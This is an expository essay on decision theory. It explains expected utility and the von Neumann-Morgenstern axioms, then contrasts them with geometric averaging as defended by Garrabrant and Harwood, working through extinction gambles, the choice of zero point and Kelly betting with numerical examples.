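# Geometric rationality and non-additive preferences over outcomes and time

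## Expected utility and what it means for preferences to be linear

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and how likely each result is. Its standard form, expected utility theory, assigns a number to each possible result of an option, multiplies each number by the probability of that result, and adds the products. The best option has the largest total. Economists and philosophers often value a life or a long plan similarly, by adding up how good it is at each moment.

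Both sums have alternatives. In *Geometric Rationality*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Garrabrant (2022) gave that name to a cluster of techniques that tend to maximize a geometric expectation, which is the product of the possible values, each raised to the power of its probability. Other alternatives, most of them older, change how probabilities are weighted or how value is combined across moments. All of them depart from the standard theory, which "lies at the very heart of economics" (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), so this section explains that theory first.

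### Lotteries and utilities

An outcome is whatever the agent may end up with. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The word is technical: an operation with a known success rate is a lottery as much as a roulette bet is, and a sure thing is a lottery with one outcome of probability 1. A preference ordering ranks lotteries. In symbols, A ≼ B means that the agent finds B at least as good as A, A ≺ B that she strictly prefers B, and A ∼ B that she is indifferent. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery L with outcomes O₁ to Oₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

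EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ).

Expected utility depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry has 5, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 for certain, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. Now change the three utilities to 2, 4 and 8. The order is the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The advice changes because the gap between the first two outcomes used to equal the gap between the last two, and now it is half as large. What could make one set of gaps right for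 a given person and another wrong?

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered in the 1940s by reading the gaps off the agent's preferences between lotteries. Write {pA, (1−p)B} for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may themselves be lotteries. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all A and B, A ≼ B or B ≼ A.
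- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles. If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Continuity: if A ≺ B ≺ C, there is a probability p strictly between 0 and 1 such that {pA, (1−p)C} ∼ B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery, with the same probability, into two lotteries never changes which is preferred. For every C and every p above 0, A ≼ B if and only if {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}.

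An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. This result also assumes that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as equal to the simple lottery with the same overall chances, an assumption that Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* lists as a separate axiom.

The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* calls completeness, transitivity and continuity relatively uncontroversial. This understates the doubts about completeness, which Robert Aumann thought perhaps the most questionable axiom of all, since it covers comparisons that nobody will ever face. The simple defence of transitivity is that an agent with circular preferences may pay for a series of swaps that brings her back to where she began (a "money pump"). People accept a small risk of death when they cross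 the street to pick up a £10 note, so continuity is plausible even in the apparent counterexample where A is death and C is a gain of £10.

The additive form of expected utility comes from the independence axiom. *On expected utility* (Carlsmith, 2022) describes an agent who ranks four possible worlds, filled with puppies, frogs, flowers and mud, from best to worst. Puppies have utility 1 and mud has utility 0. By continuity, there is some probability of puppies, with mud otherwise, at which she is indifferent between the gamble and frogs for certain. If that probability is 0.8, frogs have utility 0.8. If the corresponding probability for flowers is 0.1, flowers have utility 0.1.

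Now she faces a lottery with a 0.3 chance of frogs and a 0.7 chance of flowers. Independence lets her replace "frogs" with the puppies-or-mud gamble that she finds equally good, because the rest of the lottery stays the same. She can do the same for "flowers". Only puppies and mud remain as prizes, and the overall chance of puppies is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. The utility of the lottery is therefore 0.31, the probability-weighted average of 0.8 and 0.1.

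If the chance of frogs is p instead of 0.3, the same steps give 0.1 + 0.7p, which is a straight line. Each extra percentage point in the chance of frogs adds 0.007, whether the chance rises from 0 to 1 per cent or from 99 to 100. This is what it means for preferences to be linear in probabilities. An agent who cared about how the prizes in a lottery combine could reject the substitution, and her preferences could then be nonlinear.

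Conversely, as Stefánsson points out, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility obeys independence. Suppose two lotteries share a chance q of C and differ only in offering A or B with probability p. Then pu(A) + qu(C) ≤ pu(B) + qu(C) exactly when pu(A) ≤ pu(B), because the term for C cancels. Such a person also never ranks a coin toss between two options above both of them, because the average of two numbers cannot exceed the larger.

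### How much the numbers mean

Giving puppies 1 and mud 0 was arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and who is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. Each new number is four times the old one plus one. In general, u and au + b rank lotteries in the same order for any positive a and any b, and any two utility functions whose expected values represent the same preferences differ only by such a scale and shift, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

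The change of scale preserves comparisons of gaps between utilities, but not ratios of their levels. Cardiff's utility is 1.33 times Bangkok's on one scale and 1.25 times on the other. There is also no true zero. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) points out that it is meaningless to ask how much utility someone scored by the end of her life, since adding a million to the figure would not change anything she would do.

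Adding the same constant to every utility can change the ranking of options under a rule that multiplies utilities, but not under one that adds them. For example, the utility pairs (1, 8) and (3, 3) have products of 8 and 9. If every utility rises by one, the products become 18 and 16, which reverses the ranking, while the sums keep their order.

The numbers also don't tell us how one person's preferences compare in strength with another's. Two travellers may share the ranking and the 3/4, yet one may love Cardiff while the other dislikes every option and merely dislikes Cardiff least.

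### Three things that go by the name of risk aversion

People may use "risk aversion" to mean the diminishing value of money, a dislike of risk in utility itself, or preferences that are not linear in probabilities. Much confusion about expected utility comes from failing to distinguish these.

The diminishing value of money is the oldest of the three ideas. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli argued that an extra ducat is worth less to a man the richer he is. It can therefore make sense for a rich man to pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, and for a pauper to refuse the same offer. On a graph, utility rises with money but the curve gradually flattens, a shape called concave.

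Concave utility is compatible with the four axioms. Stefánsson considers an even chance of winning or losing £5,000. Suppose the person has £10,000 and her utility is the square root of her wealth. Refusing the gamble gives her a utility of 100, while accepting gives her either 122.5 or 70.7, an average of 96.6. She therefore refuses, and if she were stuck with the gamble, she would pay up to about £670 to escape it. Although her utility is concave in money, her expected utility is linear in the probability of winning, p. It equals 70.7 + 51.8p, so she accepts once p passes about 0.57. The axioms also allow convex utility, which represents a taste for risky sums. In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used a utility curve with both concave and convex sections to describe people who insure their houses and also visit casinos.

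It is less clear whether concavity explains why actual people are cautious. Matthew Rabin calculated that an expected utility maximizer who declines, at every level of wealth, an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 must also decline an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum, however large. Refusing the large bet whatever the prize would be absurd, yet people ordinarily refuse the small one, so something other than concavity probably explains their caution over small stakes. Rabin suggested loss aversion, a greater concern with losses than with equal gains, both measured from one's current position.

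An agent averse to risk in utility itself would prefer a sure utility of 0.5 to a coin toss between utilities of 0 and 1. No agent who satisfies the axioms can have this preference, because an outcome has a utility of 0.5 only if she finds it exactly as good as the toss. Critics reply that the attitude is real and that the definition merely rules it out. Two people may both say that a second £50 is worth as much to them as the first, yet one accepts an even bet to win or lose £100 and the other declines it, because one enjoys gambling and the other detests it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew that their framework could not represent a separate utility of gambling, and Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, thought that later readers had often misinterpreted their utility functions.

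The dispute depends on whether the goodness of outcomes can be measured independently of choices between lotteries. Many economists have held that utility only represents choices, and on that view there is no separate quantity of goodness for the agent to be cautious about. Stefánsson describes two problems with this view: higher expected utility can no longer explain a choice, and policy advice needs utilities that exist before the choices it recommends. Suppose there is an independent measure of goodness, v. An agent who maximizes the expectation of √v is cautious about goodness, but she still satisfies every axiom, with u = √v. Caution about goodness is therefore not evidence against the theory, because it shows only that u and v are different scales.

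Expected utility is linear in probabilities, whatever the shape of u. Someone could value money linearly but weight a chance p of winning as p². She would value a 50 per cent chance of £100 at £25. Raising her chance from 0 to 1 per cent would be worth a penny to her, and raising it from 99 to 100 per cent would be worth nearly £2. No utility function over money represents her preferences as expected utility, because they violate independence, although a concave utility function like that of Bernoulli's pauper could explain the £25 valuation on its own.

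### Sums over outcomes and sums over moments

Independence is one case of a more general property. The value of a whole is additively separable when it is a sum of terms, each depending on one component only:

V(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

Carlsmith calls the components "locations", and they can be possible worlds, times, places or people. A ranking passes the test if, for every group of locations, its ordering of what happens there stays the same whatever happens at the others. For example, if replacing mud with puppies on one planet is an improvement when a second planet has trees, it must also be an improvement when the second planet has sand. Gérard Debreu proved that, given at least three locations that matter and a continuity condition, a ranking passes this test exactly when a sum of this form represents it.

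Carlsmith then derives expected utility by dividing lotteries into equally likely states. A 20 per cent chance of flowers and an 80 per cent chance of frogs becomes ten states of 10 per cent each, two with flowers and eight with frogs. If the ranking is separable across states, the lottery's value is a sum of ten terms. If it also makes no difference which of the equally likely states carries which prize, all ten terms use the same function u, and the total is 2u(flowers) + 8u(frogs). Dividing by ten gives the expected utility. The second condition can fail. For example, someone who may just have eaten a poisoned sandwich would much rather win ten million dollars in the state where she lives. Carlsmith addresses this by treating each prize as an entire world, which already includes her survival or death.

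Set side by side, the two sums look like this:

| | Value | What xᵢ is | What the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over outcomes | p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) | what the agent gets in state i | the probability of state i |
| Over moments | w₁u(x₁) + … + wₙu(xₙ) | what the agent gets at moment i | the importance of moment i |

If a fair coin gives a utility of 10 on heads and 2 on tails, the average is 6. A utility of 10 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday also averages 6 if the days count equally. Someone who ranks options by their average utility is indifferent between either uneven pair and a constant 6.

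The sum over outcomes and the sum over days have the same form, but the reasons for them differ. Only one side of a coin comes up, so the prize for heads can't make the prize for tails better or worse. Monday and Tuesday both happen, so a bad Monday can make Tuesday worse, or better by comparison. Regret complicates this contrast, because someone whose coin lands tails may mind missing what heads would have brought. Carlsmith would include such feelings in the description of the outcome. This preserves the independence axiom but weakens it, because the more freely one redescribes outcomes, the fewer choices the axiom forbids.

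Doubts about summing over outcomes go back to the economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 described a pair of choices in which many people violate independence and see nothing wrong with doing so. John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility of 1982 is one of several theories that capture such preferences, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended them as rational. According to Stefánsson, most economists accept that expected utility may fail to describe behaviour but keep it as the standard of rational choice. Garrabrant's post *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* disputes that standard too, and rejects the independence axiom. Summing over moments raises separate objections. Some philosophers think a life that gets better is worth more than the same moments in reverse, and some economists use models of habit in which the value of this year's consumption depends on last year's.

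## The geometric expectation and how it differs from logarithmic utility

Take a lottery that yields the value xᵢ with probability pᵢ, where no value is negative. Its ordinary expectation E and its geometric expectation G are

E[x] = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

G[x] = x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × … × xₙ^pₙ.

The ordinary expectation E multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results, while the geometric expectation G raises each outcome to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. For an even chance of 4 or 16, E is 10 and G is √4 × √16 = 8. If the chance of 16 rises to three quarters, E is 13 and G is about 11.3.

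When every value is positive, taking the logarithm of G turns the product into a sum:

ln G[x] = p₁ ln x₁ + … + pₙ ln xₙ = E[ln x].

The logarithm is an increasing function, so the lottery with the highest G also has the highest expected logarithm. In his post *The Geometric Expectation*, Garrabrant accepts this equivalence but prefers to work with G because the geometric expectation of wealth is a number of dollars, and he doubts that anybody knows what a "log dollar" is.

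G never exceeds E. For an even chance of a or b, E − G = (a+b)/2 − √(ab) = (√a − √b)²/2, which cannot be negative. The same holds for any number of outcomes because the graph of the logarithm bends downwards, so it never rises above its tangent at m = E[x]. This means that ln x ≤ ln m + (x − m)/m. Taking the expectation of both sides removes the last term and leaves E[ln x] ≤ ln m, or G ≤ E. The two are equal only when every possible outcome has the same value.

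It follows that if someone who maximizes G chooses a gamble over a sure amount, she would also choose it if she maximized E. The converse does not hold. Given a choice between 9 for certain and an even chance of 4 or 16, she takes the gamble if she maximizes E and the 9 if she maximizes G.

### Rescaling and shifting

Multiplying every value by a constant c multiplies G by c, because the exponents add up to 1, so it makes no difference whether one counts in dollars or cents. Adding a constant to every value, such as the money someone already has, does change how a bet is valued. A reader of *The Geometric Expectation* gave the example of a coin toss that pays $0.01 or $100. The toss alone has a G of √(0.01 × 100) = $1, which is far too low a price for a bet that pays about $50 on average. For someone who already has $1,000, the possible totals are $1,000.01 and $1,100, and G is $1,048.81.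 By this measure the toss is worth $48.81 to her, close to its average payout.

The reader asked what rule makes the first calculation wrong, and another reader answered that one should maximize the bank account, not the addition to it. This is sensible advice about money, but it does not follow from the definition of G. Someone has to decide which quantity matters and what level of it counts as zero, and that decision can reverse a choice. In the example of 9 against 4 or 16, adding 8.5 to every value makes the two options equal, since √(12.5 × 24.5) = 17.5, and adding more than 8.5 makes the gamble the better option.

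### Transform, average, transform back

One can compute G by taking logarithms, averaging them and undoing the logarithm at the end. The same recipe works with any continuous, strictly increasing function f:

M_f[x] = f⁻¹(E[f(x)]).

The result is a quasi-arithmetic mean, or a quasilinear mean in the vocabulary of *The Well-meaning Economist* (2019). For an even chance of 4 or 16, different choices of f give these means:

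| f(x) | Transformed values | Their average | Transformed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 16 and 256 | 136 | 11.7 |
| x (ordinary expectation) | 4 and 16 | 10 | 10 |
| √x | 2 and 4 | 3 | 9 |
| ln x (geometric expectation) | 1.39 and 2.77 | 2.08 | 8 |
| −1/x (harmonic mean) | −0.25 and −0.0625 | −0.156 | 6.4 |

Andrey Kolmogorov and Bruno de Finetti took part in a debate about such means when axiomatic probability theory was new, as Muliere and Parmigiani (1993) recount in *Utility and Means in the 1930s*. The debate also concerned a lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent finds exactly as good as the lottery. *The Well-meaning Economist* uses the fact that each quasi-arithmetic mean is the certainty equivalent for an expected utility maximizer whose utility function is f. The person in the previous section with £10,000 and square-root utility would pay about £670 to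 escape an even chance of winning or losing £5,000, so her certainty equivalent is about £9,330. With logarithmic utility, it would be √(5,000 × 15,000), or about £8,660, and she would pay twice as much to escape.

*Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, shows that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem has a version for each of these means. If an agent obeys the axioms and has the utility function U, she also maximizes G of V = e^U, because G[V] = e^(E[U]), which ranks lotteries exactly as E[U] does. Conversely, an agent who maximizes G of some positive function V also maximizes the expectation of U = ln V, so she obeys the axioms. Replacing the logarithm with another f gives the same proof for another mean.

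Carlsmith's worlds of puppies, frogs, flowers and mud had utilities of 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. Raising e to each of these gives geometric utilities of 2.72, 2.23, 1.11 and 1. The lottery with a 0.3 chance of frogs and a 0.7 chance of flowers had an expected utility of 0.31. Its geometric expectation is 2.23^0.3 × 1.11^0.7, or about 1.36, which is e^0.31. The geometric expectation ranks all lotteries over these worlds in the same order as the original expected utility.

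Maximizing G of a single positive utility function therefore satisfies every axiom, including independence. StrivingForLegibility also takes the result to prove that an agent who would rather toss a coin between two options than have either for certain cannot be maximizing any of these means of any single function. Garrabrant's rejection of independence requires taking G across several utility functions.

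### Harwood's case for a separate rule

In *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, Alfred Harwood argues that geometric averaging is an alternative to expected utility, even if G and the expected logarithm always agree. His subject is consequentialism, the family of views on which only an act's consequences make it right or wrong, and he uses "utility" for the amount of goodness in a state of the world. He examines the criterion of choosing the option with the highest geometric average of whatever quantity one cares about.

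Harwood distinguishes the geometric expectation, G, from logarithmic utility partly because the logarithm of zero is undefined, whereas G is zero if any possible outcome is zero. Logarithmic utility also implies that each additional unit is worth less than the one before. This is plausible for money, but Harwood doubts that saving a life is worth less when ten billion other people are alive than when nine billion are.

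Harwood's main reason concerns gambles over amounts of goodness. Suppose two people agree that three outcomes contain 4, 9 and 16 units of goodness, and so agree about every choice that involves no risk. They are then offered either the 9 or an even chance of 4 or 16. The one who averages arithmetically gambles, while the one who averages geometrically takes the 9. Harwood thinks it wrong to say that they have different utility functions, because they agree about how good every outcome is. Someone could even hold that goodness is the logarithm of wealth and then average goodness geometrically. Saying that she "really" maximizes the expected logarithm of the logarithm of wealth would assume that all choice has to take the form of an arithmetic average, which Harwood rejects.

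The criterion has some attractive results. An agent who maximizes G would refuse a 51 per cent chance of doubling all the goodness in the universe at a 49 per cent risk of destroying it, whereas an agent who maximizes expected goodness would accept. She would also be less willing to gamble on tiny chances of enormous gains. Suppose a gamble has a 1 per cent chance of success and otherwise destroys half of existing goodness. By Harwood's formulas, an arithmetic averager accepts once the prize exceeds 49.5 times the present level, while a geometric averager accepts only once it exceeds about 6 × 10²⁹ times that level.

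### Whether goodness has its own scale

Harwood's two people can agree on 4, 9 and 16 only if those numbers have a meaning that does not depend on how anyone gambles. Critics reply that the numbers and the averaging rule cannot be chosen separately. For example, someone writing down the values of outcomes for a deputy to use would first need to know how the deputy will average them.

The objection is decisive for utility as von Neumann and Morgenstern defined it. Carlsmith's agent is indifferent between frogs and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of puppies and a 20 per cent chance of mud, so if puppies have utility 1 and mud has utility 0, frogs have utility 0.8. But the geometric expectation of the gamble is 1^0.8 × 0^0.2 = 0, so applying G to her utilities would rank it far below frogs, which contradicts her indifference.

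Harwood needs some other measure, and an older tradition had one. According to the chapter *Utility*, until the early twentieth century people widely took utility to be a psychological quantity, often the degree of pleasure and absence of pain. Some philosophers still defend a measure of goodness that is independent of preference. Wedgwood argues that rational choices maximize a certain kind of expected goodness instead of expected utility. He still uses the ordinary expectation, so one can accept an independent scale without accepting G.

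In *Lessons from economics*, the philosopher John Broome clarifies the dispute by reserving "utility" for a function whose expectation represents preferences, and using "good" or "wellbeing" for how well things go for a person. Many economists assume that the two are the same apart from a choice of zero and unit. Broome calls this assumption Bernoulli's Hypothesis, because Daniel Bernoulli seems to have made it in 1738. It implies that risk to a person's good is neither good nor bad. For example, if the goodness of a day were the number of hours spent thinking about philosophy, one hour for certain would be exactly as good as an even chance of two hours or none. Broome finds this unattractive because the safe option may well be better.

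He thinks that economists came to believe it partly because they used the same word for both things. Kenneth Arrow avoided the mistake in 1951, when he pointed out that if one squares a person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, the same behaviour maximizes the expected square root of the squared values. This is the theorem about quasi-arithmetic means with the square root as f.

If Bernoulli's Hypothesis is false, Harwood's criterion makes sense, but it is less of a departure than he suggests. Someone who maximizes G of a positive quantity of goodness satisfies every axiom, as did the agent in the previous section who maximized the expected square root of goodness. Her utility is the logarithm of goodness. She and someone who maximizes the arithmetic expectation of goodness have a real ethical disagreement about how bad it is to put goodness at risk.

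The criterion also needs a reason for choosing the logarithm. Harwood asks defenders of logarithmic utility why they prefer it to other functions that flatten out, such as 1/(1 + 1/x). The same question applies to his choice of a geometric average over a harmonic one, and he says only that he chose it for its history, interesting properties and relative simplicity. His strongest positive argument, about growth under repeated gambles, depends on whether goodness compounds as money does.

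Broome also defends Bernoulli's Hypothesis, which would make Harwood's criterion unnecessary. He starts from the plausible idea that one difference in wellbeing is larger than another because it counts for more when someone weighs the two against each other. Suppose x is better for a person than y, and y is better than z, but y for certain is better than an even chance of x or z. The possible loss from y to z then outweighs the possible gain from y to x, so the loss is the larger difference. It is also the larger difference in utility, because u(y) > ½u(x) + ½u(z) rearranges to u(y) − u(z) > u(x) − u(y). On this account, a person who rightly prefers 9 units to an even chance of 4 or 16 has mislabelled the outcomes, because the step from 4 to 9 must be larger than the step from 9 to 16.

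Broome calls this argument weak on its own, since it ignores the possibility that y is better because risk to wellbeing is itself bad. He thinks a theorem of Harsanyi's makes it much stronger. The theorem assumes that what is better for each person and what is better overall both satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that an option is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone. Overall value is then a sum of people's utilities, so the function that balances one person's possible gains against her possible losses also balances her gains against other people's losses. *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* (Broome 1992) extends the reasoning to good at different times. A scale that balances gains and losses across gambles, people and times has a better claim to measure wellbeing than one defined by gambles alone.

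The claim is still open to dispute. Someone who thinks that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off can accept Harsanyi's theorem and deny that utility measures wellbeing, but Broome says that she must then explain what does. Harwood must explain this too, and must also find a source for the true zero that G needs, since preferences between lotteries cannot supply one.

Suppose the agent for whom goodness is the logarithm of wealth has £10,000, faces an even chance of winning or losing £5,000, and averages goodness geometrically. She would pay about £1,483 to avoid the gamble if she counts her wealth in pounds, but about £1,435 if she counts it in pence. Switching to pence adds the same constant to every logarithm, which moves the zero point and makes her less cautious. No one's attitude to risk should depend on the unit they use to count their money.

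### Extinction and other zeros

Population size does have an obvious zero, and Harwood uses it in an example. A planet has a million people, all with lives worth living. A wizard offers them a gamble that will double the population with probability p and otherwise drive it extinct. If only the number of people matters, an arithmetic averager accepts whenever p is above one half. The geometric expectation of the gamble is (2,000,000)^p × 0^(1−p), which is zero for every p below 1, so a geometric averager refuses unless the doubling is certain.

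The rule ranks a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of extinction equal to one with a 99 per cent chance, because both have a G of zero. So although it seems wise to refuse a 49 per cent chance of extinction, the rule is too strict. Any real course of action leaves some chance of extinction, so the rule would rank nearly all of humanity's options equally.

Harwood's repair is to replace extinction with a tiny surviving fraction ε of the population. Let one gamble multiply the population by a with probability 1 − p, and let another multiply it by b with probability 1 − q. In each case the remaining probability leaves only the fraction ε. The ratio of their geometric expectations is

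a^(1−p) ε^p ÷ (b^(1−q) ε^q).

As ε approaches zero, this ratio approaches zero if p is larger than q and grows without limit if q is larger than p. The gamble with the lower chance of extinction therefore ranks higher, whatever else the two offer. If the chances are equal, the gamble with the larger of a and b ranks higher.

This breaks the tie between 1 and 99 per cent, but it makes any difference in the chance of extinction outweigh everything else. Harwood describes a choice between losing 99.9 per cent of the population for certain and taking a 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ risk of extinction, with an arbitrarily large population if extinction is avoided. The geometric averager takes the certain loss. No chance of extinction above zero is small enough to make her indifferent, so she violates the continuity axiom. Harwood admits that this is somewhat counterintuitive, but he finds it no more absurd than giving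 up a lot for a minute chance of a vast gain, as expected value can require.

The unrepaired rule breaks independence as well. It ranks two million people for certain above one million for certain, but if each is mixed with the same 1 per cent chance of extinction, both have a G of zero and the preference disappears. The repaired rule restores independence but not continuity. If ln 0 is written as minus infinity, as StrivingForLegibility suggests, the expected logarithm produces the same ties as G. The difference Harwood points out, that G is defined at zero and the logarithm is not, is therefore one of notation. The important change at zero is that no finite-valued utility function can represent the preferences.

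The geometric averager's choice can also depend on whether the bad result leaves one survivor or none, even though one survivor gives the population hardly any better chance of recovering. If one person survives, a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of doubling the population has a G of about 1.73 million, and she accepts. If no one survives, G is zero and she refuses.

An agent can refuse the 51 per cent gamble and still satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory. For example, an agent who maximizes the expected square root of the population accepts the wizard's offer only if the chance of doubling is above about 71 per cent.

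### Negative values and the cost of moving the zero

Negative values are a more basic obstacle. Calculating G for an even chance of −4 or 9 requires the square root of −4, which is not a real number, so G cannot be used to rank the lottery. If utility measures pleasure and pain, its natural zero lies between them, and many outcomes have negative utility.

When a reader of *The Geometric Expectation* raised this problem, another replied that utility should be bounded anyway. If there is a worst possible outcome, one can add a constant that lifts every value to zero or above. A third asked, "How much should you shift things by?" If the worst outcome lands exactly on zero, it takes over the role of extinction, and the agent will pay almost any price to make it slightly less likely. If it lands above zero, continuity returns, but the agent's caution depends on the constant. In the wizard's gamble,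 suppose she adds a constant to every population before she averages. The chance of doubling that she requires then changes as follows:

| Constant added to every population | Chance of doubling needed to accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 95.2% |
| 10,000 | 87.0% |
| 100,000 | 78.8% |
| 1 million | 63.1% |
| 10 million | 52.3% |

As the constant c grows, the required chance approaches the 50 per cent that an arithmetic averager needs. Choosing a zero point therefore means choosing an attitude to risk, and the idea of geometric averaging doesn't determine which to choose. For any positive c, the agent maximizes the expectation of ln(x + c), which is ordinary expected utility. If suffering has no worst possible level, no constant is large enough to remove all negative values.

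Another way to avoid zeros is to count everything of the relevant kind, as with the bank account. Harwood tests this on an example of Carlsmith's in which 1,000 people will die unless someone acts. One option saves a single person, picked at random, for certain. The other has a 1 per cent chance of saving everyone. Each person would vote for the second option because it raises their chance of survival from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If only these people count, the first option has a G of 1 and the second a G of 0, so the geometric averager chooses the first option despite the unanimous vote for the second. If a million people who are in no danger count too, the first option has a G of 1,000,001 and the second a G of about 1,000,010, so the geometric averager chooses the second.

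If G is calculated from the total number of survivors, what someone should do can depend on the fate of people they cannot help. Harwood imagines a captain whose fleet carries half of the last two million people across the galaxy. The other half are in a second fleet many light years away, and he has lost contact with it. An accident puts 500,000 of his passengers at risk, and he can either save 40,000 of them for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of saving them all. If the other fleet has perished, the safe plan has the higher G, at 540,000 against about 536,000 for the risky plan. If the other fleet is intact, the risky plan has the higher G, at about 1,544,000 against 1,540,000.

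Harwood compares this to Derek Parfit's objection that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children. He also offers a partial defence, that humanity might reasonably take fewer risks if it learned that it was alone in the universe than if it had many neighbours. This defence has some force. The problem also arises for expected utility maximizers whose utility function is neither linear nor exponential in the number of people. With a square-root function, for example, they take different risks when more people are safe elsewhere.

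## Kelly betting and the argument from long-run growth

A gambler who keeps betting her winnings multiplies her wealth with each bet, and over a long series the geometric expectation predicts her fortune far better than the ordinary expectation does. Harwood considers this a powerful reason for geometric averaging. The mathematics goes back to John Kelly, a Bell Labs researcher who wanted to give a practical meaning to the amount of information an unreliable line carries. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler with a private wire that reports the results of baseball games while she can still bet on them. The teams are evenly matched, so she can bet at even odds, but the wire is sometimes wrong.

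### How much to stake

Let q be the probability that the wire is right and p = 1 − q the probability that it is wrong. The gambler stakes a fraction f of her wealth on every game. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In a long series the share of wins approaches q, by the law of large numbers, so her average growth factor per bet approaches

G = (1 + f)^q × (1 − f)^p.

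This is the geometric expectation of the factor by which a single bet multiplies her wealth. The best stake maximizes its logarithm, q ln(1 + f) + p ln(1 − f). Setting the derivative to zero gives q/(1 + f) = p/(1 − f), so f = q − p. At even odds, then, a Kelly bettor stakes a fraction of her wealth equal to her chance of winning minus her chance of losing.

If the wire is right 60 per cent of the time, she stakes 20 per cent of her wealth, and G is 1.2^0.6 × 0.8^0.4, or about 1.02. Her wealth typically grows by 2 per cent a bet. Other stakes compare as follows:

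| Share of wealth staked | Growth of expected wealth per bet | Typical growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 60% | 12% | −8.1% |
| 100% | 20% | −100% |

Expected wealth grows fastest if she stakes everything, but then she loses everything the first time the wire is wrong. The chance that this happens within ten bets is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4 per cent. Her expected wealth after ten bets is still 6.2 times what she began with, because she has a 0.6 per cent chance of multiplying it by 1,024. Betting too much reduces the typical growth rate far more than betting too little. Half the Kelly stake gives three quarters of the growth, and double the Kelly stake gives none.

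Kelly himself was interested in a link with information theory. The fastest rate at which the gambler can grow her money equals the rate at which the wire carries information. If the wire has a 60 per cent chance of being right, it carries about 0.029 bits per game by Claude Shannon's measure. The best stake then grows her money by a factor of 2^0.029, or about 1.02, per game in the long run.

For a bet at other odds, the Kelly stake is the average profit per pound staked divided by the odds. In Harwood's example, a bet on a fair coin pays a profit of ten times the stake on heads. The average profit is £4.50 per pound, so the gambler stakes 45 per cent of her wealth. For the same average profit, the stake is smaller at longer odds. An average profit of 14 per cent justifies staking 14 per cent of one's wealth at even odds but only 2.8 per cent at five to one.

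When a race has many horses and the bookmaker takes no cut, a gambler following the rule divides all her money among the horses in proportion to their chances of winning and ignores the posted odds. She can ignore the odds because the logarithm of a payout is the logarithm of the stake plus the logarithm of the odds, and her choice affects only the first term. At even odds on two teams, she puts 60 per cent on the team the wire names and 40 per cent on the other. The smaller bet cancels part of the larger one, so the result is the same as staking 20 per cent on the named team and keeping the rest.

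### A gamble with a rising mean and falling fortunes

Ole Peters, a physicist who works on economics, uses a simpler gamble to show how the two kinds of average differ. A fair coin multiplies a gambler's whole wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The mean of the two factors is 1.05, so her expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. The geometric expectation is √(1.5 × 0.6) = 0.949, so her wealth typically shrinks by about 5 per cent a round.

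After 100 rounds, £100 has become £13,150 on average, but the typical result, with 50 heads and 50 tails, is 52p. The typical result is so much lower because a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, in either order, and a fair coin usually gives about equal numbers of each. She needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, and the chance of that is about 14 per cent. More than half of the £13,150 comes from runs with 71 heads or more, which have a chance of about 1 in 62,000.

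Harwood describes the mean as what each person would receive if a very large group took the gamble independently and shared the proceeds. Sharing also helps small groups. If three people pool their wealth after every round and divide it equally, their wealth typically grows by 1.6 per cent a round instead of shrinking by 5 per cent. A person gambling alone can also do better by keeping most of her money out of the gamble. If she stakes a quarter of her wealth each round, the factors become 1.125 and 0.9, and her wealth typically grows by 0.6 per cent a round.

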